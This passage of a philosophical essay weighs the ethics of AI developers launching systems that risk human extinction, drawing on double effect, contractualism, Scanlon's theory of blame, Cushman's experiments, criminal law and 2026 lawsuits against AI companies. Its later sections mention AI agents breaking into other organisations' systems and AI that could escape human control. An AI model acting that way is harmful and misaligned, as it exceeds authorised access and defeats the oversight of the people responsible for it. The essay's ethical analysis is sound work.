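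Parfit's view has some merit. If Allie wants Bruce dead and can find only one bullet, we can't infer from the low odds that she respects him or values his life, just as we couldn't with the successionist. But Lazar's argument from security still applies, because Bruce is more likely to survive with one bullet than with six, whatever Allie wants. And if she had six bullets and loaded only one, she chose to give him that better chance.

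The dispute affects how the two developers compare as the odds of killing everyone change. Suppose both launches do kill everyone. If Parfit is right about intended killings and Lazar is right about unintended ones, lower odds would make the reluctant risk-taker's act less grave but not the successionist's, so the gap between them would be widest when the risk was small. If Lazar is right about both, lower odds also make the successionist's act less grave, though we may be too horrified by his aim to notice.

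The revolver case also suggests that a developer can wrong people by launching a dangerous system that turns out to do no damage. Lazar says that if Allie blows up an empty building, and nobody had any prospect of being inside, she wrongs nobody, even if she thought there was an 80% chance that someone was there. The developer doesn't have this excuse, because the eight billion people she endangered were all there when she launched. Their position is closer to that of Bruce facing an empty chamber.

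### Rules for gambling with lives

Under Scanlon's test, we consider a launch for its benefits alone, so its permissibility depends on whether those benefits justify the risk. One simple rule would forbid any act whose chance of killing an innocent person is above some limit, such as 0.1%. Both launches would far exceed that limit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why few philosophers are satisfied with a rule that sets a fixed limit on acceptable risk. Nobody can say why the limit should be 0.1% and not 0.2%, and the rule has trouble with combined risks. In an example from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each skier only by shooting him. You may shoot a skier who is trying to kill people but not one who has no idea of the danger. If the chance that each skier is innocent is just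 below the limit, the chance that at least one of them is innocent could be above it. The rule would then let you shoot either skier but not both. Similarly, if the limit were 1% and ten AI developers each launched a system with an independent 0.9% risk, the rule would permit every launch, even though their combined risk would be about 8.6%.

Some philosophers reply that the limit should apply to each person's risk separately. That helps with the skiers, since neither skier's own risk of being wrongly shot is too high. But it doesn't help either developer, because everyone would die together, so the farmer's own risk from a launch is the full 10%.

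Another approach assigns numbers to the moral reasons on each side but caps how much saving lives can count. In the Encyclopedia's illustration, saving lives can never count for more than 100, however many are saved, and killing one innocent person counts as minus 1,000. No rescue could then justify certainly killing one person, but a large enough rescue could justify a 10% risk of killing one. A launch risks eight billion lives. If each death counted in full, the same numbers would permit at most about a one in 80 billion risk of killing everyone. The figures are arbitrary, but they show that a 10% risk that looks tolerable when it falls on one person can be far too high when it falls on everybody.

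Driving suggests a more promising approach. Sven Ove Hansson, whom the Encyclopedia quotes, thinks that we may expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Other drivers may put the farmer at risk, but she can drive too, and the roads bring her food and medicine. Lazar accepts a similar justification for small risks that people impose on one another while taking proper care, but not for significant risks of killing others. A launch might cure the farmer, but she can't impose a comparable risk on the developer, and she has no say in the terms.

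Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, argues that philosophers have struggled to define a right against risk because they have focused on rights rather than on risk. He distinguishes two ways of thinking about an act's risk, one of which considers what would normally happen rather than how probable harm is. This could help explain why driving seems so different from launching a powerful AI system that its developers don't know how to control. When a careful driver kills a cyclist, something has gone wrong that calls for an explanation, but deaths caused by such a system might call for much less.

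Emergencies can justify larger risks. In Lazar's example, Allie's building is about to collapse onto a school and kill scores of children, so she may demolish it even if she knows Bruce is inside. Lazar thinks the disrespect and insecurity Bruce suffers still count against the demolition, so more lives must be at stake to justify it. If that is right, cures that only just made up for 800 million expected deaths wouldn't justify the risk, since people would also have an objection to being exposed to it.

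### Prospects beforehand and victims afterwards

Contractualists such as Scanlon ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permitted the launch, but they disagree about what people's objections should be based on. Scanlon originally defended an *ex post* view, on which people object on the basis of what eventually happens to them. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends an *ex ante* view, on which each person objects on the basis of her prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out.

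James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, presents a dilemma for contractualists. If they allow *ex post* objections, they can hardly justify the risks of most public policies, since nearly every policy harms somebody in the end. If they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their theory differs from adding up harms and benefits, which most of them wanted to avoid.

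The launch is a problem for both views. Suppose a patient has one year to live, but would live another 30 if cured. A healthy child can expect to live 75 more years, and the cures would add three. If the launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone immediately, it raises the patient's expected remaining life from one year to 27 and lowers the child's from 75 years to about 70.

The patient stands to lose 26 expected years if nobody launches, and the child stands to lose about five if somebody does, so the patient's objection is the stronger of the two. It would still be stronger if she were the only sick person in the world and eight billion people were in the child's position, because contractualists don't add up smaller objections to outweigh a larger one. That can't be right. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would forbid the launch in that case, since it would count everyone's lost years.

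An *ex post* view gives the opposite result. If the launch goes badly, the child loses 75 years, whereas the patient would lose only 29 if nobody launched. The child can therefore reject the launch. But a cyclist who dies in an accident also loses far more than any one driver gains from a trip to the shops, so the same reasoning would make driving impermissible.

A defender of the *ex ante* view could say that expected years aren't all that matters. The developer would be killing the child, whereas the patient would die of an illness, and people may have a stronger objection to someone killing them than to someone failing to cure them. This reply is plausible, and it means that a developer can't justify a launch just by pointing to the people who need it most.

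The case for launching would be strongest if everyone's prospects improved. If the cures would let the child live for another 150 years, a 90% chance of getting them would give the child 135 expected years, compared with 75 if nobody launched. No one would then have an objection based on expected years. But people differ in how much risk they are willing to take. Lara Buchak, whose work the Encyclopedia discusses, argues that when our decisions affect other people, we should use their own attitudes to risk where we know them. Luc Bovens thinks it is reasonable to be more cautious on someone else's behalf than that person would be. A cautious farmer could prefer 40 more years to a gamble that averaged 80, but she can't opt out once anybody launches.

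Looking at each person's prospects also leaves out whether humanity could end. The farmer has a 10% chance of dying both if there is a 10% chance that everyone dies and if a lottery will certainly kill one person in ten, but only the first could end humanity. According to Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, both Frick and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns have argued that preventing future people from being born does not make causing extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek dispute their arguments. If future people do count, the cures would have to be worth much more to justify a launch, whichever developer was responsible.

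If possible people don't count, a contractualist can still condemn a launch for what it might do to people who are already alive. The land-clearer would also lose her main argument, because if possible people have no claim to exist, neither do the happy AI systems she hopes will take over the Earth.

None of these tests gives a precise limit on the risk a developer may impose, but they make a 10% risk to everyone look very hard to justify. A defender would have to show that the launch greatly improved nearly everyone's prospects, that waiting wouldn't make it much safer, and that it was fair to decide for people who hadn't agreed. Carlsmith thinks medical and economic benefits don't currently justify building superintelligence, which would put both developers in the bottom row of the table below. Their launches can differ in permissibility only if the cures justify the risk and aims can make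 an act wrong. Even then, on a moderate version of double effect, large enough benefits would permit both launches.

| | Aims never make a launch wrong | Aims can make a launch wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The cures justify the risk** | Both developers may launch | The reluctant risk-taker may launch, but the successionist may not |
| **The cures don't justify the risk** | Both act wrongly | Both act wrongly |

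## Degrees of wrong and grounds for blame

If the cures don't justify the risk, both developers act wrongly, but one may still do something worse than the other. Stealing a sandwich and burning down an occupied house are both impermissible, but the arson is far worse. So someone who calls the two launches equally wrong may mean only that both are impermissible, or may mean that neither is worse than the other.

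### Graver, but not newly wrong

Thomson and Scanlon think the successionist's aim affects how we should judge him but not whether he may launch. Someone could take a middle position, on which his aim can make a wrong launch more seriously wrong but can't make a permissible launch wrong. Hate crime laws work roughly like this. They add to the sentence for an assault if the attacker had a racist motive, but they don't make an otherwise legal act a crime.

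This position is harder to defend than it looks, because if the aim counts against launching, it seems that it should sometimes decide whether launching is wrong. To avoid this conclusion, a defender has to ask first whether the cures justify the 800 million expected deaths, and consider the aim only if they don't.

Suppose the cures could justify 799 million deaths, so that each launch falls short of being justified by one million. If the successionist's aim then adds the equivalent of 400 million deaths, as it did with the earlier multiplier of 1.5, his shortfall is 401 times the reluctant risk-taker's. But if the cures could justify 801 million deaths, he would do no wrong. It is strange that slightly better cures could make so much difference. The defender could avoid the jump by applying the multiplier only to the shortfall, which would make the successionist's wrong 1.5 times as grave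 as the risk-taker's. But then launching a system in order to kill everyone would be a minor wrong whenever the cures nearly justified the risk.

Lazar's claim that a higher risk makes a killing a graver wrong avoids this problem, because everyone agrees that risk also affects whether an act is permissible. Someone who dislikes both versions of the middle position could say that aims, like risk, affect both whether an act is permissible and how grave a wrong it is, or that aims affect only blame.

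### Permissible acts done badly

In a 2012 reply to Scanlon, Stuchlik accepted that double effect gives implausible verdicts in some cases if it is about permissibility. But he thought Scanlon couldn't account for how people ordinarily reason about the cases where the doctrine seems right. He therefore interpreted it as a doctrine about whether an agent acts "licitly".

Giebel, in *End-of-Life Options and Double Effect*, distinguishes permissibility, which concerns an act in the abstract, from liceity, which concerns whether the agent acts well or badly in doing it. Stuchlik holds that an act is permissible if someone with reasonable beliefs about the circumstances could do it licitly. He also points out that the doctrine of double effect was originally formulated in terms of liceity.

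Giebel discusses a doctor who prescribes painkillers in a dose that suits her patient's symptoms. Giebel thinks the doctrine of double effect would forbid the same prescription if the doctor wrote it so that the patient could kill himself by overdosing. On Stuchlik's reading, we could say that the prescription is permissible in both cases, because a well-meaning doctor could write it, but that the doctor in the second case writes it illicitly.

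The same goes for the launches. If the reluctant risk-taker can launch licitly, the successionist's launch is permissible too, but he acts illicitly because he is trying to kill people. This view resembles FitzPatrick's version of double effect but adds a judgement about what the actual agent does. It would let a regulator license the successionist without having to say that he acts well.

An illicit act isn't always blameworthy. Someone raised by a cult to believe that killing outsiders saves the outsiders' souls may not be to blame for trying to kill them, but he still acts badly. So Stuchlik's distinction differs from the one between blameworthy and blameless acts.

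The distinction is a less clear guide to what the successionist should do. If he must never act illicitly, he has to launch the system for the sake of the cures or leave it off. This is McMahan's advice again, and Scanlon's objections to it still apply. If he may act illicitly as long as the act is permissible, Stuchlik and Scanlon agree that he may launch. They would still disagree about his fault, which Stuchlik would find in what he does and Scanlon in how he decided to do it.

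### What blame does to a relationship

For Scanlon, blame responds to an act's meaning, which is the significance, for the agent and others, of the agent's willingness to act for the reasons they did. Lillehammer illustrates the difference between meaning and permissibility with a mafioso who occasionally pays for his restaurant meal because he feels like showing off. Paying is permissible, since he owes the money, but he shows no respect for the owner.

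To blame someone is to judge that his reasons reveal attitudes that impair his relations with other people, and to change your own attitudes towards him accordingly. If a friend turns out to be deceitful, you might go on dealing with him when it suits you both but stop treating him as a friend. Blaming him involves changing how you are prepared to deal with him, as well as thinking less of his character. You need not be angry or want him punished.

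Scanlon thinks this can be appropriate even if the friend couldn't have acted otherwise. So a successionist can't escape blame by saying that his upbringing or his arguments left him unable to see people's lives as a reason not to launch.

Grover, in a review of *Moral Dimensions*, asks whether Scanlon's theory of blame fits ordinary mistakes. If a manager charges an expenses claim to the wrong account, we blame him, although he has done nothing immoral. Scanlon could answer that "blame" here means only that the mistake was his. An engineer whose honest coding error makes a system dangerous may be to blame in that sense without having any attitude that damages her relations with the people the system endangers.

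The farmer presents a more serious problem, since she has never met either developer and seems to have no relationship with them to impair. Scanlon answers that all people have a basic moral relationship with one another, in which each should care whether others could accept how he treats them. Blame can change some parts of that relationship, such as willingness to trust someone or help with his projects. But even a terrible wrongdoer keeps his claims not to be killed and to be helped in an emergency.

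Suppose both systems prove harmless and cure the promised diseases, and both developers retire to the farmer's village and never work on AI again. The farmer has nothing more to fear from either of them, so avoiding them wouldn't be a precaution. She could still refuse to have the successionist to dinner because he launched his system in the hope that she would die. She needn't celebrate his birthday or help him build a house, but she should pull him out of the river if he falls in.

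How far the farmer may withdraw trust from the reluctant risk-taker depends on why she thought the launch was worth the risk. If the cures justified the risk and she took proper care, the farmer may have no reason to treat her differently from any other neighbour. If the cures didn't justify it, she gave the farmer's life too little weight. The farmer might still trust her with a spare key, since she has never wished anyone harm, but could reasonably object to her running the village's flood defences.

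In this example, the successionist's neighbours have more reason to withdraw from him than the reluctant developer's neighbours have to withdraw from her. Scanlon can say this even if both launches were permissible, so he can condemn the successionist severely without saying that he should have left the system off.

### Humiliation and planned replacement

The theory works only if we can separate an act's meaning from its permissibility. Lillehammer's example of deliberate humiliation is a problem for this separation, because the aim to humiliate seems to be part of what the person does.

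The man who failed in the talent competition would have told his friends the truth if asked, and he minds only that someone exposes his failure cruelly. So telling the story seems wrong because of the teller's reason.

Scanlon accepts that some acts are inseparable from the intentions behind them. Lillehammer considers three replies Scanlon might give about this case. The teller's reason might be evidence that he is a bully who will do worse later. It might point to a more general rule against exploiting people's vulnerability. Or it might make the act worse without explaining why it is impermissible. Lillehammer doesn't think any of these replies captures the wrong. He argues that once we understand that the teller is humiliating the man, we don't need a deeper explanation of why the teller shouldn't do it.

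Describing the successionist's launch as "planned replacement" would make his aim part of the act too, but the description alone wouldn't show that the aim makes the launch wrong. We can include an aim in the description of almost any act, including permissible ones. The nephew who visits his dying aunt to secure his inheritance is legacy-hunting, which nobody can do without wanting a legacy, but his visit is still permissible.

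Humiliation also differs from the launch because a speaker's intention can change how people experience it. A speaker who tells a story to humiliate a man usually shows that intention in his tone and timing, and the man's friends respond to it. If he told the same story kindly to comfort another friend who had failed an audition, everyone in the room would experience it differently. The launch would be the same experience for everyone on Earth even if the successionist secretly changed his mind and began to care about the cures.

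To make the cases more alike, suppose the teller has a good reason to comfort his friend and tells the story exactly as a kind person would, but his aim is to embarrass the man. I think many people would say that he is allowed to tell it, though they would think badly of him if they found out his aim. If so, Lillehammer's example is better evidence against openly treating people with contempt than against acting on a secret aim.

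Attempted murder resembles planned replacement more closely. It requires aiming at a death, and a surviving victim would think that aim matters to more than our judgment of the attacker's character. Scanlon can reply that attempted murder is almost always wrong for another reason, because it endangers the victim without justification. The successionist's case is unusual because the cures might justify the danger, even though he doesn't care about them.

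### Blaming people who mean no harm

A developer's attitude can damage people's relations with him even if he doesn't aim at harm. A racer knows that his system might kill everyone but doesn't much care, and launches it to beat a competitor. A sincere successionist, by contrast, launches his to reduce suffering, has published his reasoning and would stop if someone showed him a mistake in it.

Double effect gives grounds for a special objection to the successionist, as it does to Lippert-Rasmussen's altruistic terror bomber, but not to the racer. Yet it isn't obvious that the successionist is more to blame than the racer. He has considered the farmer's interests, which the racer hasn't, and made the terrible judgment that other interests outweigh them. He at least recognises that he owes her a justification, though his justification is that the world would be better without her.

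Dread does not excuse the reluctant risk-taker either. She may understand much better than the racer what she could do to people, and she goes ahead anyway. Her dread counts in her favour when it changes her conduct, for example if she gives up a profitable lead to test the system for another year, but otherwise the farmer has little reason to be grateful for it.

Critics have blamed real developers without accusing them of wanting anyone to die. The day after Coxon resigned, the computer scientist Cal Newport responded with *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of "disregard for the safety of the general public". He thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of AI agents that run for long periods without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He argues that the companies could stop working on these agents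 with almost no effect on their projected revenue.

If Newport is right, the benefits of AI can't justify this particular risk, because the companies could provide most of those benefits without taking it. That would make the work wrong whatever the developers hoped for. Newport also suspects, without being certain, that an ideology of technological salvation motivates them, but his main complaint doesn't depend on this.

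Newport treats the developers unfairly in places. Hubinger and Marks were warning people about a danger, which is different from threatening to kill them. Newport says they declared that they had no interest in stopping, but neither of them says so in the statements Newport quotes, and Hubinger says the company is trying its best.

Newport also doubts that such agents could become superintelligent on their own and endanger humanity's existence. So he blames the developers partly for accepting a risk of extinction that he doesn't think they are imposing. Scanlon's theory can explain why this is coherent. In Lazar's revolver case, Allie would show contempt for Bruce even if she mistakenly believed the gun was loaded.

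Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, joined other critics in signing *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI despite warning that such AI could escape human control. It calls the company's pursuit of power "reckless" but says this is done "in the name of the greater good", so it doesn't accuse the company of wanting a disaster.

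It also says that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees but has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". If the company presented itself as more concerned about safety than it was, that would be one of Scanlon's expression cases, and a separate wrong from endangering people. But "quietly" is a poor description of the February 2026 policy change, which the company announced and defended in public.

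The signatories include McMahan, who thinks aims affect permissibility, and R. Jay Wallace, who thinks resentment and indignation are central to blame. Philosophers can blame a company for recklessness without agreeing about double effect or what blame is. Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, also signed, so the signatories probably don't all object to the same things.

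Some people have also changed how they deal with the developers. Newport welcomes a call by the AI researcher Gary Marcus to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan 2026) describes the company as losing allies that helped make it. Under Scanlon's theory, such withdrawals would be blame if people made them because of what they thought a company's conduct showed about its attitudes. A customer who joined a boycott only to put pressure on a company would not be blaming it.

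### How people judge wrongness and blame

Scanlon's theory suggests that an agent's aims should matter much more to blame than to permissibility, but experiments on ordinary moral judgement have found something different.

In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) asked volunteers on a website to judge short stories about people who might harm someone. In one story, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. Cushman varied whether she believed the heat would burn her partner's hand, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. There were eight settings, each with eight versions, and every volunteer read one version of each setting. In the first two experiments, separate groups of 160 people used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the behaviour was, how much blame the agent deserved, how permissible the behaviour was and how much punishment the agent deserved.

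Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained:

| Judgement | Belief that harm would follow | Desire for harm | Whether harm happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

In these experiments, judgements of wrongness and permissibility depended almost entirely on the agent's mental state, while blame and punishment also depended on the outcome. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) still cites the experiments as evidence that people judge wrongness mainly by mental states.

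Wanting the harm explained more of the variation in permissibility than in blame, which is evidence against Scanlon, but weaker evidence than it seems. Belief had by far the largest effect, and even someone who thinks aims are irrelevant can say that Jenny shouldn't weld the metal if she has good reason to expect a burn. Wanting a harm also isn't the same as aiming at it, since Jenny could weld only to finish the sculpture while hoping that her partner gets burned.

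Another problem is that a seven-point scale from "permissible" to "forbidden" lets people express how bad an act is as well as whether anyone may do it. Finishing a sculpture doesn't justify burning someone's hand, so Jenny acts wrongly whenever she expects the burn. People who rated her act worse when she also wanted the burn may have thought that her malice made the wrong more serious. A test of the matched pair would need a story in which the benefits justified the risk, and separate questions about whether the agent may go ahead and how bad it would be to do so.

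The effect of outcomes on blame is easier for Scanlon to accept, since he could say that a careless attitude has more significance for people when it has harmed them. Cushman gives the example of two drunk drivers in Massachusetts who lose control on the same icy roads. The one who hits a tree can expect a $250 fine, while the one who kills a girl faces at least two and a half years in prison.

Outcomes could seriously distort how we judge AI developers. In the matched pair, nine launches in ten harm nobody. Cushman found that when someone tried to cause harm and failed, people lowered their ratings of blame more than their ratings of wrongness. Survivors of the successionist's launch might therefore judge him too leniently because he had cured them. Kupfer et al. add that people sometimes infer an agent's state of mind from the result, so a developer whose risky launch succeeded might look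 prudent, even though the same decision would have looked callous if the launch had failed.

Cushman's third experiment found another possible distortion. This time, when Jenny didn't burn her partner, he burned himself on a different piece of metal. People blamed her less than they had when nobody got hurt, even if she had been trying to burn him. Similarly, if one developer launched a dangerous system that did no damage and a competitor's system then caused a disaster, the public might focus on the competitor and forget that the first developer had taken the same risk.

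### Purpose and recklessness in criminal law

Criminal law distinguishes people who cause harm on purpose from those who only risk it. Antony Duff's chapter *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* distinguishes the two by whether the action would fail without the harm, which is the test that Foot's examples suggested.

The Model Penal Code, which dates from 1962 and has influenced the criminal law of many American states, grades offences by the defendant's state of mind. Someone acts purposely if she consciously aims to cause a result, and knowingly if she is practically certain her conduct will cause it. She acts recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Killing someone purposely or knowingly is murder. Killing recklessly is usually manslaughter, but it is murder if the recklessness shows extreme indifference to human life.

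Neither developer knows that people will die, since the chance is only 10%. They could be tried only if the launch were harmless, because no court would be left if everyone died. Although both took the same risk, the successionist could then be charged with attempted murder, one of the most serious crimes in the Code, while the reluctant risk-taker could be charged with reckless endangerment, a misdemeanour under the Code.

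The difference would be even greater if the cures justified the risk. The reluctant risk-taker wouldn't be reckless, because recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk. The successionist would need a separate defence. The Code has one for people who cause harm to avoid a greater evil, but it might not cover someone who wasn't trying to avoid any evil that the law recognises.

The legal philosopher Douglas Husak thinks accepting that intentions are irrelevant to permissibility would create problems for criminal theory, which he discusses in an essay reprinted in *The philosophy of criminal law* (Husak, 2010). Some crimes depend on an intention that accompanies otherwise lawful conduct. Anyone may carry a crowbar down the street, for example, but in many places it is a crime to carry one in order to break into a house. If the state should punish people only for acting wrongly, and the intention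 can't make carrying the crowbar wrong, it is hard to see why the state may punish it.

Thomson and Scanlon can answer part of this objection. They never denied that intentions affect how culpable someone is, so they can accept that a murderer deserves a longer sentence than a reckless driver. They can also say that the man with the crowbar is dangerous because of what he is likely to do next. That second reply doesn't apply to the successionist, who has no further control over his system. If the cures justified the launch, Thomson and Scanlon would have to say that he did nothing wrong by launching, even though he was trying to kill everyone. Many people would find it very hard to acquit him on those grounds.

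Another theory of criminal law grades defendants without treating purpose as a separate category. Alexander and Ferzan argue that a person's culpability depends on the risks he believes he is imposing and his reasons for imposing them. The harm he actually causes doesn't affect what he deserves. On their view, the successionist would deserve no less punishment if everyone survived. He would be more culpable than a developer who took the same risk to cure diseases, because his reason was worse. But the racer's reason is also bad, so the racer might deserve nearly as much punishment as the successionist.

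Courts can also order a company to stop without convicting anyone of a crime. In November 2026 four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They are suing under a California law against unfair competition.

Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) bases its opening argument on incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems and on warnings by the companies' own leaders. It cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper considering harms that could permanently destroy humanity. It argues that the companies know they have no reliable way to control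 their systems.

The argument depends on what the companies know and risk, not on anybody wanting AI to replace humanity. The plaintiffs could make it against either developer in the matched pair. They could make it more easily against a developer who had warned the public than against one who had the same evidence and kept quiet, although the quiet developer would be no less dangerous and probably more to blame.
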